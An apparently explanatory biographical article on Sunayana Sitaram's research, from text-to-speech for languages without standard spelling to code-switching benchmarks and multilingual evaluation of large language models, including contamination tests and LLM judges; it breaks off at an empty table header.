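# Sunayana Sitaram: From Speech Synthesis at Carnegie Mellon to Evaluating Language Models at Microsoft Research India

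## Ahmedabad and Carnegie Mellon: building voices for languages with few resources (to 2015)

Sunayana Sitaram is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore who studies how well language technology works outside English. Since 2023 she has led evaluations of large language models (LLMs) in dozens of languages. LLMs are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks given in ordinary language. Her work matters to AI evaluation because a good score in English is weak evidence about other languages. In a podcast interview released in May 2024, she said that abilities a model shows in English do not always hold elsewhere (Microsoft Research, 2024).

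A low-resource language has little recorded speech, digital text or labelled data for building technology, however many people speak it. Labelled data is material that people have marked by hand, for instance by tagging each word as a noun or a verb. Konkani, on India's west coast, has more than eight million speakers and still counts as low-resource. Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models.

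Code-switching means using two or more languages in one conversation or sentence; some papers call it code-mixing. Sitaram and Black's *Speech Synthesis of Code-Mixed Text* gives an example from the comments on a Hindi recipe website: "Heavy Cream kya hai Ye kaha se milegi", or "What is heavy cream, where can it be found?" The first two words are English, and the rest are Hindi typed in Latin letters.

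Sitaram grew up in Ahmedabad, in the Indian state of Gujarat. As an undergraduate she met the principal of a school for blind children there, who was himself visually impaired. He used optical character recognition to turn images of letters and documents into digital text, and TTS to hear them without depending on anyone else. This worked in English but not in Gujarati, his native language, and he told her it would be great if somebody built a system for Gujarati. She took that up as her undergraduate project. In the interview with Microsoft Research, she described all her work since as addressing the same gap between English and languages with fewer resources.

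From 2010 to 2012 she was a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where she worked with Jack Mostow on the prosody (rhythm, stress and melody) of children's oral reading. In the summer of 2012 she was an intern at Microsoft Research India and helped to build a speech recogniser for farmers in rural central India. It had a small vocabulary, which reduces the amount of recorded speech such a system needs.

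She then did her doctorate under Alan W Black at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, graduating in 2015. Her Microsoft Research staff page gives the thesis subject as pronunciation modelling for low-resource languages, while on the podcast she described it more broadly as TTS for such languages. The narrower description fits her papers from the period well, since much of that work concerned how software can determine which sounds to produce when the written record is missing or incomplete.

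### A voice without a spelling system

Developers usually build a text-to-speech voice from recordings paired with an accurate transcript, but nobody can supply an accurate transcript for a language with no standard spelling. Konkani speakers, for example, write in Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Latin, Kannada, Malayalam and Arabic letters.

In the 2013 paper *Bootstrapping Text-to-Speech for Speech Processing in Languages without an Orthography*, Sitaram, Palkar and colleagues described a specific use for TTS where there is no text to read. A bilingual speaker reads a prompt in Hindi and says the same thing in Konkani. With enough of these pairs, an operator could type a new Hindi sentence, translation software would convert it into a string of Konkani sounds, and the synthetic voice would speak them. A telephone service could then give out information in Konkani without anyone having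 to invent a spelling and teach it.

The method began before Sitaram joined the work. Palkar, Black and Parlikar (2012), in *Text-To-Speech for Languages without an Orthography*, tried it on Marathi, Hindi and Telugu, treating each as though it had no script. They started with a recogniser made for another language and set it to output phonemes, the individual sounds that distinguish one word from another, instead of words. The recogniser's acoustic model, which matches stretches of audio to phonemes, came from English, which has large amounts of recorded speech. Its phoneme language model, which gives the probability that one phoneme follows another, came from a language closer to the target.

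The researchers use the resulting string of phonemes, mistakes included, as a transcript, and train a new acoustic model on it and the same recordings. This model learns from far less speech than the English one did, but all of it is in the right language and voice. They use the new model to decode the recordings again and produce a new transcript, then repeat the process. After each round they build a voice and score it, and they keep the transcript from the best-scoring round as, in effect, an invented spelling.

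The score was mel-cepstral distortion (MCD), which measures how much the sound spectrum of a synthetic sentence differs from that of a real recording of the same sentence after software aligns the two in time. Lower scores are better. Scores depend on the speaker and the recording conditions, so they can't be compared across languages. The smallest difference that matters to a listener is also uncertain, with the group's papers giving values of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1.

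For Marathi, with about 30 minutes of speech, retraining cut the distortion from 7.124 to 6.620. Palkar and colleagues built two more voices from the true Marathi text to find the causes of the remaining distortion. The distortion was 6.006 when they mapped that text to the English recogniser's 39 phonemes, and 5.780 when they used the full set of Devanagari letters. Most of the gap between 6.620 and 5.780 came from recognition errors, and a smaller part came from an English phoneme set too limited for Marathi.

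The 2013 paper, with Sitaram as first author, used English and German and larger amounts of speech. The team did not yet have the parallel recordings it wanted, so it generated 1,000 or 5,000 utterances with an existing synthesiser and then ignored the text. In German, the best voice built this way scored 2.304, against 2.120 for a voice built from the correct phonemes and 1.753 for one built from the correct words, so knowing where words begin and end evidently helped a good deal.

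Listening tests gave weaker evidence of improvement. Sitaram and colleagues played 25 English sentences to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 250 judgements for each comparison. Listeners found the voice from the fourth round more understandable in 46% of judgements and the voice from the first, unrefined transcript more understandable in 40%. Chance could easily produce that difference of about 15 votes. The fourth-round voice also did about as well as the one built from correct phonemes (43.6% to 40.5%), although their distortion scores differed considerably. Sitaram and colleagues called the speech only "somewhat understandable".

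Later that year, in *Text to Speech in New Languages without a Standardized Orthography*, Sitaram, Anumanchipalli and colleagues ran the procedure on real recordings in eight languages. Several of these languages have good writing systems, which the team did not use for the test. The team used an English acoustic model throughout, which they acknowledged gave English an unfair advantage.

| Language | Minutes of speech | Phoneme language model | Effect of retraining on distortion |
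|---|---|---|---|
| English | 111 | German | Fell; best at round 7 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 62 | German | Fell through to the last round |
| Dari | 52 | Marathi | Fell through to the last round |
| Pashto | 39 | Marathi | Fell for three rounds, then levelled off |
| Thai | 25 | Marathi | Fell, with one temporary rise |
| Ojibwe | 12 | German | Rose slightly, then fell; best round 1.43 below the start |
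| Inupiaq | 5.5 | German | Rose |
| Konkani | 5.5 | Marathi | Rose |

Retraining helped with half an hour of speech, and with 12 minutes for Ojibwe, but not with five and a half minutes. The authors suspected that the two languages for which it failed had complex sound systems as well as too little audio. One of them was Konkani, which they had used to explain why such a system would be useful.

They also tried grouping phonemes into larger units, because single sounds carry little information about rhythm and intonation. The simplest method, joining phonemes into syllables using rules written for English, worked best. It reduced distortion from 4.787 to 4.165 in Dari, but only from 5.328 to 5.26 in English. Yet listeners strongly preferred the syllable voice in both languages, by 72% to 6% in Dari and 68% to 4% in English. The panels were tiny, with five people for Dari and seven for English,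 but margins that wide are hard to dismiss. The English result also shows that listeners can clearly hear a change that hardly affects the automatic measure.

A more elaborate scheme used the pitch of the recordings to find accent groups, runs of syllables that share a single intonational accent. Ten English listeners preferred it to plain phonemes by 78% to 12%. Preferences between it and syllables were about even, at 43% to 47%.

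### Learning a pronunciation from the recording

The second strand dealt with languages that have a standard script, but one that leaves out some sounds. Arabic writers, for example, usually omit the marks for short vowels, and readers fill them in from context. Sitaram, Jeblee and Black looked for the missing vowels in the recordings they were using to build the voice, since the speaker had pronounced every word. They presented this work in 2015 at Interspeech, a speech research conference, as *Using Acoustics to Improve Pronunciation for Synthesis of Low Resource Languages*.

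The letters k-t-b, a textbook case rather than one of their own, can stand for *kataba* ("he wrote") or *kutub* ("books"). Suppose the speaker reads a sentence about books. The word goes through the loop like this:

1. The pronunciation dictionary has both versions, with *kataba* first as the default. An acoustic model trained on other Arabic speech, using the default pronunciation for every word, provides the starting point.
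2. The software already has the words of the sentence and only needs to match them to the audio, a step that engineers call forced alignment. Where the dictionary offers a choice, it picks the version that fits the sound best. Here that is *kutub*, and the transcript now carries a tag for the second pronunciation.
3. The researchers train a small new acoustic model on the speaker's recordings and the corrected transcript, so that the vowels in *kutub* no longer count as examples of the vowels in *kataba*.
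4. They align everything again with the new model, build a voice and measure its distortion on sentences kept aside for testing. When the figure stops improving, they stop.

The team used two sets of recordings in Iraqi Arabic and one in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Their Iraqi dictionary had about 88,000 words, 11,000 of them with more than one pronunciation and some with as many as eight. Distortion fell from 4.67 to 4.21 and from 4.88 to 4.35 on the Iraqi sets, and from 6.64 to 6.34 on the standard one. Nearly all the gain came in the first round. Sitaram and colleagues cite an estimate that an improvement of 0.12 is equivalent to doubling the training data.

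A finished voice has to read new sentences for which there is no recording. The team therefore trained a decision tree for each ambiguous word, which chose a version by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the surrounding text. The trees used the parts of speech of the word and its neighbours, and later their stems, prefixes and suffixes. They chose the right version 93% of the time in Iraqi Arabic and 76% in Modern Standard Arabic, where the team had less training data and an error-prone dictionary. The dictionary had errors because the team had compiled it by matching sound labels to words, and the Arabic article *al* often runs into the end of the word before it.

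Four native speakers compared Iraqi sentences with and without the predicted pronunciations. They only slightly preferred the predictions and often did not notice the difference. For Modern Standard Arabic, the researchers highlighted the ambiguous word and asked in which version it sounded correct. Nine listeners judged ten pairs each and chose the prediction 64% of the time, the dictionary default 4%, and neither 31%. This result was more convincing even though the predictor was less accurate, most likely because the question had changed. The test shows that people can hear the correction when they listen for it, but it is less clear how much the correction improves ordinary listening.

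Hindi posed the opposite problem. A Devanagari consonant carries a short neutral vowel, the schwa, unless another vowel sign replaces it, but speakers drop many of these schwas in the middle and at the end of words. Software that pronounces them all sounds wrong to a native speaker. Hindi has hand-written rules for dropping schwas, though exceptions make up around 11% of the vocabulary, and other Indian languages that drop schwas lack such rules. The team therefore treated Hindi as if it had none. They trained a classifier on Assamese and applied it to Hindi. It used the length of each sound and the recogniser's confidence in it to separate real schwas from spurious ones.

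On 400 hand-checked words, its precision was only slightly better than chance. Using the most frequent prediction for each word helped, and ten native speakers preferred the resulting voice by 59% to 30%. However, they were comparing it with a voice that never dropped a schwa, which was easy to beat.

In a side experiment in the Hindi work, Sitaram and colleagues compared a voice that used the hand-written schwa-deletion rules with one that kept every schwa. The MCD scores differed by just 0.05, but native speakers easily heard the difference. Schwa deletion affects about 40% of the words in that Hindi collection, so the errors were common, but they were acoustically small and barely changed an average taken over all the audio. The researchers concluded that MCD might be the wrong measure for the problem and began looking for better ones.

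### First work on mixed languages

Sitaram dates her code-switching research to her arrival at Microsoft, and she doesn't mention the subject in either of her descriptions of her thesis. Some of the groundwork came earlier, from the Blizzard Challenge, an annual exercise in which teams build voices from the same recordings and listeners rate the results. In 2014 the organisers added sentences that mixed English words into Indian languages, although the recordings contained no English.

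Sitaram and Black describe a simple system that treated any word in Latin letters as English, looked up its American pronunciation, and replaced each English phoneme with one from a set that the Indian languages share. Some English sounds have no counterpart in that set, so the match was rough, but they hoped the substitutions would approximate an Indian speaker's accent. Their voices were rated the most natural for Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and Rajasthani in 2014, and for Hindi in 2015. They point out that naturalness tests pronunciation only indirectly, and they took the ratings mainly as a sign that the approach did no harm.

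That account appeared in May 2016, after Sitaram had finished her degree but still under a Carnegie Mellon affiliation. She had moved to Bangalore as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research India by the time of a follow-up later that year, *Experiments with Cross-lingual Systems for Synthesis of Code-Mixed Text* (Sitaram, Rallabandi and colleagues, 2016). Code-switching became her main subject there, under the laboratory's Project Melange.

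## Microsoft Research India: speech and text that mix languages (2016–2022)

The researchers on Project Mélange wanted to understand the grammar of sentences that mix languages and why people mix them, and to build software that could handle such speech and text. According to Microsoft Research's archived page *Project Mélange*, they reused single-language data wherever they could, because there was often too little mixed data even to get a system started.

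Sitaram did much of her work in these years with two colleagues, Kalika Bali and Monojit Choudhury. In a podcast on mixed language, Microsoft Research (2020) described Bali's field as speech technology and the use of linguistic models to make talking to a computer more natural. Choudhury had helped run search contests involving Hindi words typed in Latin letters. He and Bali had also studied which language Hindi-English speakers on Twitter choose to express opinions.

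All three worked on a 2017 study of how to order a model's training text, the 2018 paper on artificial sentences described below, and the 2021 paper behind the LITMUS Predictor. Choudhury, but not Bali, co-wrote GLUECoS. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, lists a 2024 paper by all three. Choudhury had left the lab for Microsoft's Turing group in 2022, and he is now a professor at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Bali was still at Microsoft in 2026, when she argued at India's AI summit that Western models overlook caste, as Outlook India (2026) reported in *AI Summit 2026*.

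Code-switching is difficult for a system built for one language. There is little mixed text to learn from, since people rarely mix languages in formal writing, and mixed speech is hard to collect and harder to transcribe. Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters have no standard spelling to follow, so *nahi*, *nahin* and *nhi* can all mean "not", while *main* may be an English adjective or the Hindi for "I". The language can also change at any word, so the system can't use one dictionary and grammar for the whole sentence.

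Even a large collection of mixed-language data consists mostly of stretches in one language or the other, with few of the switches between them that a model most needs to be trained on. Pratapa, Bhat and colleagues (2018) guessed in *Language Modeling for Code-Mixing* that a mixed-language system would need 10 or 100 times as much data as a single-language system of similar accuracy.

### Artificial sentences from a rule of grammar

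Pratapa, Sitaram and their four co-authors tried to make up for the shortage by generating mixed sentences. They followed the equivalence constraint, a linguistic theory that Shana Poplack proposed in 1980. Under this theory, speakers switch languages only where the word order of the two languages agrees, so that no part of the sentence breaks both grammars at once.

Their example starts with "She lives in a white house" and its Spanish translation, *Ella vive en una casa blanca*. The rule allows *Ella lives in una casa blanca*, because both languages put the place after the preposition. It forbids *Ella lives en una casa white*. Spanish puts this adjective after the noun and English puts it before, so an English adjective in the Spanish position fits neither grammar. (The paper prints *Elle* for *Ella*, a slip into French.)

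To apply the rule on a large scale, the team used Bing's translation software to translate English tweets into Spanish and Spanish tweets into English. They then translated the results back and dropped pairs where the back-translation differed too much from the original. Other software matched the words in each pair and worked out the structure of the English sentence, which the team then transferred to the Spanish. The program generated 31 million mixed sentences from 100,000 pairs.

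That was far too many, and they switched languages at 35% of word boundaries, compared with about 10% in real mixed tweets. The researchers therefore picked five sentences per pair so that the rate of switching matched that of real tweets.

They used the sentences to train a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to come next. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty, roughly as the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. The team limited themselves to 5,000 real mixed tweets for training, reasoning that most language pairs have very little mixed text.

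| Training text, in order | Perplexity, newer tweets | Perplexity, older tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 1,607 | 892 |
| English and Spanish, then real mixed tweets | 1,041 | 861 |
| Artificial mixed sentences, then English and Spanish, then real mixed tweets | 986 | 772 |
| The same, with random mixing in place of the rule | 1,060 | not given |

The artificial sentences cut perplexity by 5% on one test set and 10% on the other. The gain on the newer tweets was about what the team got by doubling the number of real tweets. Training with randomly mixed sentences that switched languages at the same rate made the model slightly worse than training without artificial text, which is good evidence that the grammar rule mattered.

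The method can supplement real data but not replace it. Without the 5,000 real tweets, adding artificial sentences raised perplexity on the newer test set from 1,607 to 1,641. With 50,000 real tweets, the benefit almost disappeared (812 to 808). On the newer tweets, the best model overall was no better than the baseline at the points where the language switches (a perplexity of 4,912 against 4,824), so its advantage there must have come from other parts of the sentence. On the older tweets, it reduced perplexity at the switches from 7,913 to 6,547. Pratapa and colleagues measured only word prediction, not how much the method would improve speech recognition or translation.

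### GLUECoS: one benchmark for several tasks

By 2020 many developers had moved to multilingual BERT (mBERT), a Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They fine-tuned it for each task by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Some researchers believed it could handle code-switching, but they had tested this on only one task and one dataset.

Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2020), in *GLUECoS*, put together a broader test from 11 datasets. Sitaram, who was one of the five authors, describes herself on her Microsoft Research page as having spearheaded it. The name refers to GLUE, a popular set of English tests. GLUECoS has six tasks:

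- Language identification: label each word with its language.
- Part-of-speech tagging: mark each word as a noun, verb and so on.
- Named entity recognition: find the names of people, places and organisations.
- Sentiment analysis: decide whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral.
- Question answering: answer a question from a passage of text.
- Natural language inference: decide whether a statement follows from a text or contradicts it. The texts here were conversations from Bollywood films.

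The first four tasks cover English-Hindi and English-Spanish, and the other two only English-Hindi. The team compared mBERT with an older technique, cross-lingual word vectors, which represent a word and its translation as similar lists of numbers. They also trained a modified mBERT on millions of artificial mixed sentences, generated using the method Pratapa and colleagues had described, and 93,000 real ones per language pair. All scores below are out of 100.

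| Task | Languages mixed with English | Best word vectors | mBERT | Modified mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Hindi | 95.2 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| Language identification | Spanish | 93.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, first set | Hindi | 78.1 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, second set | Hindi | 61.0 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Spanish | 89.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
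| Named entity recognition | Hindi | 72.4 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| Named entity recognition | Spanish | 54.2 | 59.7 | 61.8 |
| Sentiment analysis | Hindi | 51.3 | 58.2 | 59.4 |
| Sentiment analysis | Spanish | 62.9 | 66.0 | 69.3 |
| Question answering | Hindi | 65.6 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Natural language inference | Hindi | not tested | 61.1 | 63.1 |

mBERT beat the word vectors everywhere, and the modified version did better still on nine of the 11 datasets. Khanuja and colleagues took this as a sign that mixed language is more than two languages added together, and that a model needs to see the mixture itself. Some of the differences are small, though. The question-answering test had 63 items and the inference test 130, so a few answers could account for the gaps between the two versions of mBERT on either.

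Language identification was close to solved. Models did worst on inference, where the best one was right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two possible answers.

The authors found English-Hindi harder than English-Spanish overall, although its scores in named entity recognition were much higher. They suggested that Spanish and English mostly keep their own word order in a mixed sentence while Hindi and English do not, and that the varied Latin spellings of Hindi caused errors when software converted them to Devanagari. The datasets also differ in size and source, which makes the two pairs difficult to compare.

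### LITMUS: estimating a score without a test

GLUECoS needed labelled data for every task and language pair. Most languages had none, even for text that didn't mix languages. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022), which Sitaram co-wrote, reported that models such as mBERT supported around 100 languages, but most tasks had test sets in fewer than 20. The LITMUS project aimed to estimate how models would score in languages without test sets.

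In *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021), Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues trained a program, much smaller than the language model itself, to predict the model's scores in cases where it had not been tested. For example, XNLI, the standard test of natural language inference, covers 15 languages, including Hindi and Urdu but not Gujarati. A developer can fine-tune a model on labelled examples in one language, test it in all 15, and repeat this for each of the other languages, which gives 225 scores. The program learns the pattern in such scores and uses it to estimate scores for new cases, such as Gujarati.

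The program uses four main facts about the target language:

- The amount of raw text in that language in the model's original training data, on a logarithmic scale.
- How well that training data covers the language's grammatical traits. Yoruba counts in twenties, for instance, which few of the other languages do, so the model has seen little text with that trait.
- Its shared vocabulary with the language of the labelled examples. This is the number of word fragments that occur in both languages divided by the number that occur in either.
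- The distance between the two languages in sentence structure, which the team took from a database of the world's languages.

When developers fine-tune on several languages at once, the program also uses the number of labelled examples from each language. It predicts a score by combining many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.

Srinivasan, Kholkar and colleagues turned this into a public tool in 2022, described in *LITMUS Predictor*. If the program had been given some results for a language, its estimates for other mixtures of training data were off by less than one point out of 100 on average. For a language with no results, the average error was 4.6 points for inference, 8.1 for part-of-speech tagging and 9.9 for named entity recognition.

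The tool's developers called the estimates "fairly accurate" in both situations. The 2021 results are less encouraging because they compare the predictor with a very simple guess, the average score of the other languages. When mBERT learned from one language at a time, the guess was off by 13.7 points on named entity recognition and the predictor by 15.5. On part-of-speech tagging, both were off by about 10 points. The predictor was closer on inference, with an error of 2.8 points against 3.3, but scores there varied so little that guessing was easy. It did better when the tested model had learned from several languages, though not on every task.

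Srinivasan and colleagues could also check their estimates only in languages that had tests. Languages without tests tend to have less data of every kind, so the estimates for them may well have larger errors.

The predictor was much better at comparisons. Given a new language and two possible sets of training data, it correctly identified which would give the higher score at least 90% of the time. A developer enters the number of examples they can afford to label and the languages in which they could collect them, and the tool uses these comparisons to search for the split across languages that should help most. The search can aim for the best average score or for a higher score in the lowest-scoring language.

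In 2022 Sitaram and other researchers ran a contest to improve on the predictor. Ahuja, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2022) report in *The SUMEval 2022 Shared Task on Performance Prediction* that five teams took part. The best team cut the average error on unseen languages from 8.8 points to 7.3, partly by adding information about each language's script. In named entity recognition, that team's predictions were within five points for 11 of 17 new languages, but its largest error was about 25 points.

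LLMs have since replaced mBERT and its contemporaries for most of this work, so the GLUECoS and LITMUS scores are now historical. Both lines of research continued with the newer models. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), which Sitaram and Bali co-wrote, tested seven LLMs on the sentiment of WhatsApp chats in Swahili, English and Sheng, a Kenyan urban speech variety. Some models scored well but their explanations missed the context, while two versions of GPT-4 handled the mixture much better.

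Choudhury and others returned to prediction without Sitaram. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of software agents, running on GPT-4.1, that search published papers for related results and estimate the missing score. The agents' average error was about 10 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4.1 alone. When asked for the best model or language, they were right only 21.6% of the time.

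### Surveys, workshops and research fellows

Sitaram also ran special sessions on code-switching at the Interspeech conference from 2016 to 2018 and co-organised workshops on the subject in 2020, 2021 and 2023, according to a 2024 copy of her Microsoft Research staff page. She and her colleagues reviewed more than 250 papers for *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019).

Sitaram worked with linguists on a second survey, *A Survey of Code-switching*. Doğruöz, Sitaram and colleagues (2023) argued that computer scientists had concentrated on better methods and largely ignored the linguistic and social side. The criticism applies to GLUECoS too, since none of its six tasks involves who is mixing languages or why.

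She had an applied role at Microsoft for part of this period, according to a copy of her professional profile on the recruiting site Stackforce. She later directed the lab's Research Fellow programme, which prepares young people in India for careers in research, engineering or business. It had around 65 fellows when Analytics India Magazine profiled her. Her staff page still listed the directorship in 2024 but no longer did by early 2026. Her list of former interns and fellows includes Simran Khanuja, first author on the GLUECoS paper, and Anirudh Srinivasan, first author on the LITMUS paper.

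## Testing large language models across languages (2023–2024)

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Sitaram and her colleagues asked whether the new models had narrowed or widened the gap between English and other languages. Unlike mBERT, an LLM could attempt a task from written instructions without fine-tuning, but it had been trained mostly on English, which made up about 93% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3.

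The team first tried to answer the question with a project called MEGA. *MARI Seminar June 28 Multilingual Evaluation of Generative AI* (Ahuja and Ochieng, 2023) lists Sitaram as the project's lead.

### MEGA: the new models against the old

*MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) tested three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) and BLOOMZ, an open model trained on 46 languages, on 16 existing datasets covering 70 languages. It compared them with older models, the strongest of which was Microsoft's TULRv6. Most of the older models had learned each task from English examples only before being tested in the other languages.

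Each LLM received an instruction in English, a few solved examples (usually eight) and the item to solve. The examples were in either the item's language or English. In a third version, translation software first translated the item into English.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on XNLI, the test of whether one statement follows from another. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

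| Model | English | French | Swahili | Urdu | Gap between English and Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 80.8 | 73.4 | 49.7 | 57.2 | 23.6 |
| TULRv6 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.2 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 49.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 16.8 |

GPT-4 had a smaller gap between English and other languages than mBERT but a larger one than TULRv6, so whether the gap had narrowed depends on which older model is used for comparison. In her 2024 interview with Microsoft Research, Sitaram called the results mixed and said that the gap had sometimes grown because English scores had risen sharply. That explanation doesn't fit XNLI, where GPT-4 scored lower than TULRv6 in English too.

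TULRv6 also led on most of the other tasks, but not on commonsense reasoning. In XCOPA, one of the commonsense tests, a model must choose which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event. GPT-4 scored 93.2 in Haitian Creole, against 78.0 for TULRv6, but trailed in Tamil, 79.6 to 85.4. Neither model did much better than chance in Quechua.

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 78.8 on the Hindi-English inference test from GLUECoS, well above the modified mBERT's 63.1. It scored slightly below the modified mBERT on English-Spanish sentiment.

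Newer models have replaced every model in the table, so these scores can't show how large the gap is today.

### Why script matters

The LLMs did best in languages with a lot of text on the web, especially those written in Latin letters. Part of the reason is the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model processes. A tokenizer built mainly from English text keeps common English words whole but breaks up words that were rare in that text. Computers also store a basic Latin letter as one byte and a Tamil character as three, so a tokenizer that falls back on single bytes turns Tamil text into very long sequences. OpenAI's tokenizers split the average Tamil or Malayalam word into about ten tokens.

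Companies charge for LLMs by the token, and the same message costs more in Tamil than in English because it takes more tokens. Less Tamil text also fits into the model at once. The older text-davinci-003 could take only 4,096 tokens, too few to hold some question-answering passages along with the solved examples, so the MEGA team used search software to pick out the part of the passage most likely to contain the answer. It picked the right part 86% of the time in English but only 6% in Telugu. With these excerpts, text-davinci-003 scored 5.8 out of 100 on the Telugu questions, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had room for the whole passage, scored 70.9.

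On six tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo did significantly worse in languages whose words its tokenizer split into more pieces. These languages also tend to have less training text, so the two causes are hard to separate. French and Japanese allow a partial check because OpenAI's tokenizers handled them about equally well, but GPT-3's training data had roughly 3.5 billion tokens of French and 214 million of Japanese. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 72.1 in French and 67.2 in Japanese. The amount of training text evidently matters too, although the team had to use GPT-3's figures because OpenAI had not published any for its later models.

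Translating the question into English first often helped. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, translation raised GPT-4's score in Burmese from 77.6 to 93.2. The gain was smaller in other cases. GPT-3.5-Turbo's XNLI score in Urdu, for example, rose from 49.1 to 54.0, still far below its 76.2 in English. By 2024, Sitaram thought the tokenizer problem had become well known and that developers of models for particular languages were working on it.

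### MEGAVERSE: large models and small ones

Other companies had released many new models by the time the team finished MEGA. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to 22 datasets and 83 languages, including more African languages. It added Google's PaLM2, Gemini Pro and Gemma, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral from the French company of the same name, and several models that handle images.

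GPT-4, PaLM2 and Gemini Pro beat the smaller models on most tests, and the difference was greatest in low-resource languages. On questions in ten African languages, GPT-4 did best, while Llama 2 and Mistral did very poorly in all of them. Sitaram pointed out that a start-up that chose a small model to save money could lose much more quality in Hindi or Swahili than in English.

Some of the worst scores probably reflect the format of the test more than the model's ability. Llama 2 scored zero in every language, including English, on the story-ending test, where guessing between the two endings would score 50. A model can score zero there only if it doesn't answer in a form the scoring software recognises. The MEGAVERSE team left those results out of its analysis.

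IndicTrans2, a smaller system built specifically to translate Indian languages, translated much better than any of the LLMs. The LLMs were also better at translating from Indian languages into English than the other way round. In a dialogue test that mixed Hindi and English, all the models did worse on most measures than in either language alone.

### Contamination

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the test items or translations of them, a problem called contamination. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used.

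Translating test sets doesn't solve the problem, because contamination can pass from one language to another. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes an experiment to show this, in which researchers translated three English test sets and further trained two multilingual models on the translations.

The MEGA team first checked for contamination by asking GPT-4 to describe each dataset. It correctly described eight out of 15. This was weak evidence of contamination, since GPT-4 could have learned those facts from research papers without seeing the test items. The team argued that contamination might be hiding an even wider gap between English and other languages. That would be true only if contamination had raised scores more in the other languages than in English, which the team didn't measure.

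MEGAVERSE had GPT-4 and PaLM2 reword test items and then pick the original from four versions. Both picked it much more often than chance on four of the five datasets. The method is less reliable in languages the model handles badly, because clumsy rewordings could make the original easy to spot.

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, used a stricter statistical test that other researchers had devised. It works as follows:

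1. Take the test items in the order in which their creators published them, and calculate how probable the model finds that sequence of text.
2. Shuffle the items many times and calculate the probability of each new order. The team used 768 shuffles for each of 48 portions of the data.
3. Compare the two. A model that has never seen the dataset should have no preference for the published order, so a clear preference suggests that it has.

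The team tested seven models on seven benchmarks and found signs of contamination in 45 of the 49 combinations. Chance can't explain that result, because the threshold allowed a false positive only about once in 750 tests. All seven were open models that anyone could download, because the method requires access to a model's probabilities, though the paper's abstract mentions both open and closed models.

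For MEGAVERSE, the team had tested earlier versions of three of the models on five of the same benchmarks. Seven of those 15 model-benchmark pairs had shown no contamination, but all 15 showed it with the newer versions. The researchers expected the problem to persist because developers usually reuse old training data and add to it.

The test assumes that the order of the items carries no information, which is doubtful for a benchmark such as XQuAD, where several questions in a row can be about the same passage. That order might be more predictable even to a model that has never seen it. The test also can't show how much of a benchmark a model has seen or how much this raised its score. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reprinted the results two years later.

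### Language models as judges

Most of these benchmarks have fixed answers that software can check. There is no single correct summary or letter, so someone has to decide whether each one is accurate and sounds natural. Native speakers do this best, but they are expensive and, for some languages, hard to find. Many researchers therefore turned to LLM judges, which are language models that score other models' answers.

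In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), Hada, Gumma and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge by comparing its ratings with more than 20,000 human judgements in English and eight other languages. Three native speakers rated each text, and GPT-4 rated it using similar instructions. The criteria included how natural the language sounded, how well the text carried out the task, and whether it contained invented or offensive material.

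The team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. In English, agreement among people was 0.98, and GPT-4's agreement with their majority view was 0.97. In Japanese, the figures were 0.91 and 0.78.

GPT-4 usually gave the top mark, even when people disagreed or gave a lower one. In Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, it gave the top mark to nearly all the texts that had divided the human raters. This also casts doubt on the high agreement figures, because most of the texts were good and a judge that always gave full marks would have agreed with people most of the time.

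In another check, the researchers shuffled a tenth of the words in each text and asked GPT-4 to rate again how natural it sounded. For one of the three writing tasks, GPT-4 did not lower any scores in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers suggested that flexible word order in the two languages might explain this, but Chinese depends heavily on word order, so it is more likely that GPT-4 failed to detect the shuffling.

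The team then built a dataset with more bad texts in it. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *METAL*, had GPT-4 write a good and a deliberately bad summary of 100 articles in each of ten languages, and kept one of the two at random. Three trained native speakers rated each summary, as did GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and PaLM2. GPT-4 with detailed instructions came closest to the human ratings overall, but its agreement with people varied greatly:

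| Language | Natural language: people with each other | Natural language: GPT-4 with people | Invented content: people with each other | Invented content: GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
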